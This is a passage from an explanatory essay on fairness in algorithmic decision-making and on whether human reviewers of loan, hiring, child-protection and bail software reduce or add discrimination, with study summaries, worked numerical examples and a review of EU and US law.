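### Is it wrong to act on an accurate group statistic?

Some philosophers think fairness mainly requires that a score mean the same thing for everyone. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires. If a score of 20 percent meant a higher risk for one group than another, he says, people would be treated differently because of their group. Benjamin Eva thinks that average scores should follow the groups' base rates, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. On either view, Clarke's accurate score does not wrong her, and removing her postcode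 could make the scores less fair.

Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. The software may be calibrated for ethnic groups and for men and women, but not for young widows in Clarke's street. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every group, so Hu denies that a score can mean the same thing regardless of group.

Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that a decision-maker should care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that she doesn't. The tool in the example above passes this test, even though its false positive rates are very different, because the ratio is the same in both groups (560 to 360 in group A and 280 to 180 in group B).

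Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for everyone else. The tool is wrong about 31 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. If A is the disadvantaged group, Lazar and Stone would ask whether better data could narrow that gap. They worry that people who accept such a model reinforce existing injustice, particularly when past injustice caused its lower accuracy.

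Frederick Schauer points out that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon, and many people would think it unfair to search only the riskier ones. The pension ruling follows similar reasoning. Its drawback is that men pay the same as women but die sooner on average, so they help to fund women's pensions.

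Other writers think the wrong lies in how using the statistic affects people who are already worse off. Deborah Hellman argues that a decision can wrong someone by "compounding" an injustice they have already suffered. Suppose employers refused to promote Clarke because of her ethnicity, and she now earns too little to move out of a poor district. If a lender refuses her a loan because of her address, it makes that earlier injustice worse, even if its prediction is accurate.

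A speaker at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) doubted Hellman's idea and was more concerned that decisions can prolong patterns that undermine equal status and opportunity, whatever has happened to any particular applicant. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a related worry, that the same people may lose out in a large number of decisions. If five lenders each refuse 30 percent of applicants for unrelated reasons, all five will refuse only two or three applicants in 1,000, compared with 300 if they all use the same software.

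This concern also helps explain why a difference between ethnic groups matters more than a difference between left-handed and right-handed applicants. *Relative notions of fairness* observes that race and gender have historically been organising principles of many societies, which can shut people out of jobs, education, credit and housing at once. A left-handed person who is refused a loan is unlikely to face the same obstacle everywhere else.

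Some objections don't depend on comparing groups. A defendant may say that the state has no right to jail him for a crime he hasn't committed, and equal error rates across groups would not resolve that objection.

These disagreements affect what a reviewer could usefully do. If Hellman is right, the loan officer might learn something relevant by asking Clarke how she came to live where she does, because another applicant with the same postcode may have suffered no injustice. If the concern is future patterns, Clarke's own history matters much less, and the officer would need to know how lenders treat the whole district.

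## Whether human reviewers reduce or add discrimination

Clarke's loan officer can't find a discriminatory pattern in a single file, but her decisions can contribute to one. If she approves more people from one ethnic group than from another at the same score, her overrides change the lender's overall record, even unintentionally. Lawmakers who rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination expect such changes to make the record fairer. Sometimes they do, but reviewers have also passed on the software's bias or added their own.

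### Professionals with a biased or an unbiased aid

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether human reviewers reduce or add discrimination. It asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, and gave some of the professionals advice from software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

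The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they each received about €4.30, which was then tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers trained software to predict who would be in the top 30 percent at each task. One version used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The other also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

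Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided without the software, 474 had the version without gender and nationality (the "fair" version), and 477 had the version with them. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate.

| Software | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
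|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Without gender and nationality | No clear bias | Bias towards Germans not reduced |
| With gender and nationality | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed both versions equally often, despite the warning about one of them. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. This weak influence still turned a bias towards women into a bias towards men. The software's advice didn't earn them more money, although most would have earned more by always following either version.

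Beforehand, 60% of the professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either version of the software as with no software. The fair version therefore didn't stop people from acting on their preferences, but it also didn't make it easier for them to do so, as some researchers had feared it would.

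Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this well, since the participants were experienced professionals who knew which software was biased. It is less informative about reviewers who have information the software lacks, because the professionals and the software had at most the same six facts about each applicant.

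Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the banking software's measured accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845, and the hiring software's from 0.913 to 0.845. Always predicting that an applicant would miss the top 30 percent would score about 0.7. The drop of about seven points could be larger or smaller with new applicants, because the researchers had no separate test set. They estimated accuracy by repeatedly training the software on four fifths of the 528 applicants and checking it on the remaining fifth, and they acknowledge that this may make the software look better than it is.

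People followed a biased AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 résumé-screening experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues. The researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI that could favour a particular race. When participants had no AI, or one without a racial preference, they chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

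The researchers matched the résumés for quality, which may explain why people followed the AI so readily. If two candidates are equally good, a participant has little reason to object to either and can notice the bias only by keeping track of race over many choices. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. So a prompt to think about bias can help, though participants in the European experiment followed the biased software despite a much plainer warning.

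### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

In a study of real hiring, recruiters reduced the bias of software that suggests candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 job openings at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each opening, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about twenty people. Since 2023, the software has first offered a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can open or skip.

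Kaya and Bogers calculate the shares of women and men in the database whom recruiters contact, then divide the women's share by the men's. If recruiters contact ten of every 1,000 men and eight of every 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, all openings (hypothetical) | 0.699 |
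| Recruiter who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who opened the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiter, choosing from the list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiter, searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The combination came closest to equal rates, which is surprising because the list alone was the least equal. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking through the list influenced the recruiters' later searches, but they can't say how. The recruiters are very unlikely to have been counting women, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them.

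The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may instead reflect the kinds of jobs for which recruiters opened the list. They were not randomly assigned to open it, and often decided based on the industry or how hard the post looked to fill. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it would rise if recruiters tended to open the list for office jobs and skip it for building work. The difference is small enough for this to matter.

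There is stronger evidence that recruiters improved on the list. Across the same jobs, those where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top candidates and 0.791 for the people recruiters picked from it. When recruiters searched by themselves, the ratio also rose as they looked more closely at candidates, from 0.687 for the people whose entries they viewed to 0.813 for those they contacted.

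These averages combine occupations with very different ratios. Recruiters contacted women electricians 0.59 times as often as men with CVs in the same field, and women medical secretaries 2.43 times as often. The overall ratio could therefore be close to 1 even if recruiters overlook many women in one field and many men in another.

### Screeners in Allegheny County

Screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County made the racial gap in investigation rates smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, but under the screeners the difference was 9 points. In interviews, the screeners described weighing the whole situation and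 making allowances for the tool's limitations.

Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports figures from a Carnegie Mellon University team. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool flagged 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children.

Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the research described a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff use the tool. The county also complained that the data were old, so the researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) likewise calls Cheng's comparison purely theoretical, because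 the county never intended the tool to work without people.

The county is right that nobody proposed to let the tool decide alone. But it also presents the screeners' power to override the tool as a safeguard, and comparing their decisions with the tool's is a reasonable way to test whether that safeguard has any effect.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examine whether the tool changed the screeners' decisions. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which the screeners were free to decide. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

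| Who decided | Gap in investigation rates | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| Screeners without the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | About 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |

So it can be true both that the screeners corrected the tool and that the tool corrected the screeners. The exact differences between the rows are unreliable because the studies cover different periods and reports.

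Some of the original gap reflected differences between the reports, such as the allegation and the number of children. Among otherwise similar reports with the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by about half. The largest change was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 points shrank by 6. Before the tool was introduced, a few of the 29 screeners with enough cases to compare had much larger racial gaps than their colleagues. Afterwards, their decisions were closer to everyone else's.

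This result warrants caution. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county and still work with it. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then grew again, although the improvement lasted for the highest-risk reports.

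The gap in how often children entered foster care within three months also fell by an estimated 1.7 points, or about half, though this result is less certain. The people who investigate families never see the score, so if the effect is real, it must have come from a change in which families they visited.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in child protection avoids the problems of comparing different years. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score also reduced racial gaps in contact with the child protection system, particularly among low-risk children. Only 4 percent of the children were Black, so the finding is based on relatively few families. Workers' decisions did not move closer to the tool's predictions, so the gaps can't have narrowed simply because workers followed the tool.

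### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Bail judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap when they departed from a tool's recommendations. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level over the phone, and in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that 90 percent of cases qualified, whereas judges had previously waived money bail in only 32 percent. Judges could easily override the recommendation, since they only had to give a reason such as "flight risk".

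Judges often departed from the recommendation. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. The Intercept (2020) reports that this happened with moderate scores, and quotes Megan Stevenson, who has also studied the Kentucky law. Judges can interpret a vague label to fit what they already believe, and by Stevenson's account they took "moderate" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when he was Black.

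*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 working paper about the same reform, describes a second cause. Judges in counties with a larger share of white defendants followed the recommendations more often. This can create a racial gap across the state even if no judge treats defendants differently because of race.

Suppose one county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black ones, and another has 50 of each. Judges in both require money from 60 percent of defendants, whatever their race. After the reform, the first county's judges halve this to 30 percent for both races, and the second county's judges change nothing. Across both counties, 41 percent of white defendants and 55 percent of Black defendants now have to pay. A reviewer who examined any one judge's decisions would find no discrimination, because the gap arises from most Black defendants being in the county that changed nothing, while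 most white defendants are in the other.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges could also depart from a risk tool. They reported that these departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants than for white defendants with comparable scores. They also found that judges were lenient towards young people despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so this leniency may be deliberate rather than a mistake about risk, but race can't justify a longer sentence.

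### Why the results differ

The direction of each side's bias matters more than the word "oversight" suggests. As a rough model, suppose a reviewer's decisions are a weighted average of the software's advice and her own inclination. If *T* is the gap the software would produce alone, *P* is the gap she would produce alone, and *w* is the weight she gives the software, the resulting gap is

w·T + (1 − w)·P

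In this example, positive numbers mean a bias towards women and negative numbers a bias towards men. A reviewer with a bias of +4 points who gives 30 percent weight to software with a bias of −20 ends up at −3.2, so she favours men even though she mostly follows her own judgment. With unbiased software she would be at +2.8. This is roughly what happened with gender in the European experiment. If she gave the biased software one sixth of the weight, the two biases would cancel out, but only by luck. If she shared the software's bias, they could not cancel out at any weight.

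The averaging model doesn't fit Allegheny County. An average must lie between the two numbers averaged, but screeners with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone and, in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, a smaller gap than screeners without it. If this difference is real, the screeners and the tool must have been wrong about different families. The tool gave higher scores to families with long records in public systems, and Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the Associated Press that middle-class white families tend to have fewer such records. A screener who hears that the new allegation is minor can discount a high score. A low score may reassure a screener who has reacted too strongly to an alarming call.

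That requires information about the case, which the Allegheny screeners had. The professionals in the European experiment could correct the software only with their own views about the same few facts. But more information doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination. Screeners can often learn a child's race from the caller's description or the database, and judges may respond to a defendant's address or manner in ways that disadvantage one group. The Danish recruiters had less information of this kind, which may have helped them discriminate less.

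Reviewers' own preferences are also part of the explanation, and no tool in these studies removed them entirely. They matter most where reviewers can easily override the tool and its recommendation leaves room for interpretation, as in Kentucky. The studies can't show whether judges there were more prejudiced than screeners in Pennsylvania, because nobody has given both groups the same cases.

In Albright's explanation, judges also consider blame, and a lenient recommendation reduces the blame they expect for releasing a defendant. In this account, a judge requires money bail when that expected blame outweighs the expected drawbacks of detaining the defendant.

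A recommendation that reduces a judge's blame equally for all defendants can still produce a racial gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge counts detaining someone as a harm of 2 and being blamed for a crime after release as a harm of 10, so she requires money bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 20 percent. The recommendation cuts the blame to 5, so she now requires bail only above 40 percent. The tool rates two defendants as moderate risk, but she believes the white defendant's risk is 30 percent and the Black defendant's is 45 percent. She would have required bail from both before the recommendation, but now requires it only from the Black defendant because she reads the same rating differently for each.

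Allegheny County's better result may be partly because screeners there needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the reduction in the racial gap to this default, because the largest change was among families with the highest scores. A screener who might have rejected a flag more readily for a white family than for a Black one now had to justify that decision to a supervisor.

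A glitch in the tool weakens this explanation. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, it hid more than two thirds of the flags that screeners should have seen. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that the glitch affected only a small fraction of reports, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. They kept the wrong scores out of their own analysis by recalculating all scores with a later version of the tool, but the screeners still had to use the scores they saw on the screen. If most of the flags were missing, the default can't have caused the whole effect that the study attributes to it.

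### What a smaller gap says about accuracy

A reviewer can reduce a racial gap by making better decisions, worse decisions, or a mixture of both. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports about Black children and 1,000 about white children, and 200 children in each group are in danger. Screeners investigate 500 of the reports about Black children and 400 of those about white children, a gap of 10 percentage points, and find 180 of the 200 children in danger in each group. The table shows the results of three ways of closing the gap.

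| Change | Children in danger whom screeners miss | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 540 |
| Drop 100 needless investigations of Black children | 40 | 440 |
| Drop 100 investigations of Black children at random | 76 | 476 |
| Add 100 investigations of white children at random | 37 | 637 |

The first change benefits everyone. The second leaves 36 more Black children in danger without help. The third finds three children in danger but also sends investigators to 97 more white families needlessly. All three changes would look equally successful in a report that gave only the racial gap.

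A gap between groups doesn't prove discrimination by itself, because the groups may face different risks. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* therefore compares release rates for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Rittenhouse and colleagues use a similar measure for children, based on whether a child left at home would enter foster care within six months. By this measure, the unjustified gap in investigations was about 9–10 percentage points before the tool and about 6–7 points afterwards. These are ranges because nobody knows what would have happened to every child under a different decision.

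Foster care is an imperfect measure of danger, since social workers and courts decide who enters it and may be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan by Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same happens in Allegheny County, some of the Black children the study counts as in danger were not, and the gap in the screeners' decisions may be less justified than it seems.

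With that reservation, the error rates suggest that the tool made the screeners' decisions more accurate as well as more equal. A missed case here is a report that screeners closed although a child entered foster care within six months. A needless investigation is one that confirmed none of the allegations, though it may still have helped the family.

| Share of all reports | Before the tool | With the tool |
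|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Missed cases, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Needless investigations, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Needless investigations, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups. Needless investigations did not fall similarly among reports that the county was legally required to investigate, so a general change in reporting probably isn't the cause. Missed cases fell by 22 percent for white children but only 11 percent for Black children. Screeners had been about twice as likely to miss a case involving a Black child as one involving a white child, and afterwards they were 2.3 times as likely, even though the gap in investigations had narrowed.

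The Danish portal offers a rougher check on whether greater equality lowered the quality of the candidates. Candidates whom the recruiters contact can say whether the job interests them. Openings with a higher ratio of women to men received slightly more positive answers (a correlation of 0.067), so recruiters don't seem to have contacted more women by choosing people who didn't want the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so nobody can say whether these candidates were better at the job.

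## Giving each correction to the people and the stage that can do it

If the lender lets its loan officer override refusals freely, she can correct Adams's income and take account of Brook's recovery, but she can also favour applicants she likes. If the lender restricts overrides to prevent favouritism, she may leave Adams's typing error uncorrected.

Suppose the software refuses 300 applicants, half of them from Clarke's ethnic group. Typing errors caused ten of the refusals in each half. The officer also approves some applicants who tell her that their circumstances have changed. These stories are equally common and equally good in both groups. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen under three rules.

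| Rule | Typing errors corrected | Other approvals, Clarke's group | Other approvals, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer may override freely | 16 of 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A manager must agree to every override | 6 of 20 | 4 | 4 |
| A payslip is enough to correct an income, and a manager must agree to anything else | 16 of 20 | 4 | 4 |

The second rule removes the difference between the groups, but ten more people lose a loan over a typing error because the officer doesn't want to keep bothering her manager. The third rule avoids this by treating the two corrections differently. But some of the 32 approvals it prevents would have gone to people like Brook. None of the rules helps Clarke, whose postcode still counts against her.

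The lender could help Clarke by removing the postcode from the software's inputs. But if the officer thinks Clarke's district is risky and can reject people the software approves, she can undo the change case by case. She could give a plausible reason for each rejection, such as a recent change of job, even if she would have overlooked the same fact in an applicant from across the river.

### Correcting the facts

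The best time to correct Adams's income is before the software calculates her score. One way to do this is double entry, in which someone types a form twice and a computer compares the results. In 2011 Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 students to use double entry, to check their typing by eye, or to type the data once. Students who checked by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do measurably better than those who typed the data once. Almost none of the errors were blank or outside the permitted range, so software that looked only for impossible values would have missed nearly all of them.

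The lender could get a second income figure from the applicant's employer and ask the officer to open the payslip only when the two figures differ. The officer would need to check it then because a mismatch, like those in Michigan's fraud cases, doesn't show which figure is wrong.

Reviewers also rely less on wrong advice when it is easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when its explanation was easy to check, and when they could earn more for a right answer. This suggests the lender should display the payslip next to the typed figure rather than in another system.

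Another approach is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often with these three designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people disliked the most effective designs, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

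Recording a judgment first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The loan officer could avoid much of this problem by recording a fact instead of a prediction. If she copies Adams's income from the payslip before seeing the figure the software used, she has no opinion about Adams to defend, and a computer can compare the two numbers.

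Planted errors help reviewers stay alert when real errors are rare. Airport software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea in 2007, after several other remedies had failed. They gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback after each picture. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

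Practice with failures also helped in a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

A lender can also use planted errors to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If it plants 100 typing errors among 10,000 files and the officer catches 70, she probably catches between 61 and 79 percent of errors like these. The lender would have to remove the planted errors before anyone was denied a loan because of them. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Allegheny County could not have tested its reviewers on its glitch this way, because nobody knew about the glitch.

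### Finding the cases that need tailoring

Brook's recovery isn't in the lender's data, so a data check won't find it. One way to use a reviewer's time well is "learning to defer", in which software is trained to choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. It should pass a case to the reviewer when she is less likely to be wrong than the software, by enough to justify her time. This is different from passing her every uncertain case, as another invented example shows.

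| Kind of application | Number | Software's error rate | Officer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 700 | 2% | 4% |
| Short credit history | 200 | 20% | 12% |
| Irregular income | 100 | 30% | 30% |

The software alone would make 84 mistakes and the officer alone would make 82. If she decides the applications with short credit histories and the software decides the rest, the total falls to 68. Sending her the applications with irregular incomes as well would add 100 reviews without preventing any more mistakes, although the software does worst on these.

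In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied this approach to past breast screening records from Britain. It would have reduced false positives by 25 percent without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by 66 percent. But the study simulated the results using decisions doctors had already made, and doctors might behave differently if they saw only the cases the software passed to them.

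A Swedish trial tested a simpler version on real patients. Software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two, whereas two radiologists normally read every image. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the results for about 106,000 women. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from varying the number of radiologists per case.

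Both studies concern images available to the software and the doctors. Software can't choose who needs a reviewer based on a fact it doesn't have, and Brook's file may look just like those of people whose income is still low. The lender could ask every refused applicant whether anything important has changed since the period the records cover, then refer those who can name and document a change to the officer.

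Requiring a reason for each override can prevent some careless changes. In an experiment Paul Goodwin reported in 2000, people made fewer changes that harmed a statistical forecast's accuracy when they had to say explicitly that they wanted to change the forecast and explain why. The reason should name the missing fact so that a colleague can check it, as in "Back on full pay since March, letter attached" rather than "good character".

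Reviewers may find ways around such a rule. In Virginia, pretrial officers must justify an override to the court in writing. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system and found that officers also changed the information that went into the score, without leaving a record. For example, one item in Virginia's tool is whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer argued that undeclared work should count, because the item was meant to establish whether the defendant's time was structured. He may well be right, but another officer could answer differently for an identical defendant, and neither choice would appear in the log as an override. The lender could have the same problem if its officer can edit an income figure more easily than she can override a score.

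Some organisations might prefer to limit how far a reviewer can adjust a score. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A limit on adjustments reduces the harm from noise, but it also blocks large adjustments that are well supported. If the officer could take at most five points off a score, Brook's would fall from 20 to 15 percent and he would still be refused, even with a letter from his employer that justifies taking off twelve.

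Reviewers need feedback to learn which adjustments work. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In their review, Berger and colleagues were more hopeful about experiments that told people the right answer after each case. To give the loan officer such feedback on refusals, the lender would have to approve a random selection of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Lending to fifty people with a predicted default risk of 20 percent would lead to about ten defaults, but the lender could then compare the officer's guesses with what happened.

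The lender could also give more freedom to officers whose overrides have worked. The differences in skill among bail judges persisted over time, which supports this idea in principle, but it takes a long time to identify a good officer. If an officer approves sixty people scored at a 20 percent risk of default and only 12 percent default, the difference could still be due to chance, because the margin of error is about ten points either way. With 400 such loans the margin falls to four points, but an officer may need years to make that many overrides, and the lender then has to wait two more years for the outcomes. A good repayment record is also not evidence that she treats ethnic groups fairly.

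### Correcting bias across many cases

Clarke needs someone to compare large numbers of decisions and change the lender's policy. An auditor should count the software's outputs and the final decisions separately. Suppose the software would approve 60 percent of Clarke's group and 70 percent of other applicants, and after human review the figures are 58 and 72 percent, so the gap has grown from 10 to 14 points. The auditor needs both counts to see that 10 of those points came from the software and the officers added 4.

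Since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission an annual bias audit of some hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law applies only if the software replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer can therefore skip the audit if it decides that its recruiters have enough influence, even though recruiters can add bias of their own.

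Once an audit has found a problem, managers can change what the software predicts, the information it uses, or the threshold for a decision. The best example of changing the prediction is the hospital software. Patients of different races with the same score had differed in how ill they were, and most of that gap disappeared once the software predicted health as well as cost.

Changing the inputs is less predictable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, leaving out nationality didn't stop the professionals from favouring Germans. A correction that works on old data also needs testing on new cases, as Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows. The software selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and its partners reported in 2025 that the developers had reweighted the training data because an early version wrongly flagged too many people who were not Dutch.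 In a pilot with new applications, the revised version wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

A lender can also change its threshold for everyone. If it raises the threshold from 15 to 30 percent, it will approve Clarke without using her ethnicity, along with everyone else who scored 20 percent. The lender's managers should make that choice, because they can see the total cost in defaults and have the authority to accept it.

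Human reviewers sometimes undo these changes. In a 2019 experiment by Andi Peng and colleagues, people ranked job candidates from lists with different shares of men and women. Balancing the lists corrected gender bias for some professions but had no effect for others, where people had persistent preferences. The lender would therefore have to repeat its audit after the officers review the new scores.

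### Warnings to judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the report came with written warnings. These say, among other things, that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

In 2021 Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but didn't change their bail decisions or help them identify who had reoffended. Wording the warnings more simply made no real difference.

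Engel and Grgić-Hlača also combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for right answers. Participants then followed the advice less, but mainly when it was close to the truth, so the stronger warning did harm. Judges might have responded differently from jurors, and the court's warnings concern sentencing, not bail. Still, telling people to check the aid also did little in Skitka's flight simulator experiments. A judge who has been warned that a tool may be biased still doesn't know which defendant it has scored wrongly, or by how much.

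### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions such as explicit consent or contractual necessity. Under these two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

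These rights mainly support tailoring, because they give Brook a chance to tell someone about his recovery. They also let Adams dispute her income. They help Clarke much less, because she can contest her own refusal but doesn't receive the figures for other applicants.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having an officer sign each refusal therefore may not exempt the lender from Article 22. The European Commission has since proposed loosening the article, but a draft compromise between national governments appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

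Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including most software that scores people for credit. It requires developers to design them so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. These requirements mostly help reviewers correct factual errors. A reviewer can also override an output to tailor the decision to a person's circumstances, but only if somebody tells her what is unusual about the case. Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act only partly supports these aims, pointing to its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

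The Act has a stricter rule for matches made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can make exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the false matches will get through, compared with half if the same lookalikes fool them both. The second person helps most if she has different evidence, such as an alibi. The rule helps correct errors, and it reduces bias to the extent that the software makes more false matches for one group.

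Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Our lender could therefore keep its current software for years without meeting the requirements.

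The same amendment adds Article 4a, which lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A lender that buys its software may use this permission to audit decisions about Clarke's group, but the article doesn't require it to.

In September 2026, California passed a law that bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the software's output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

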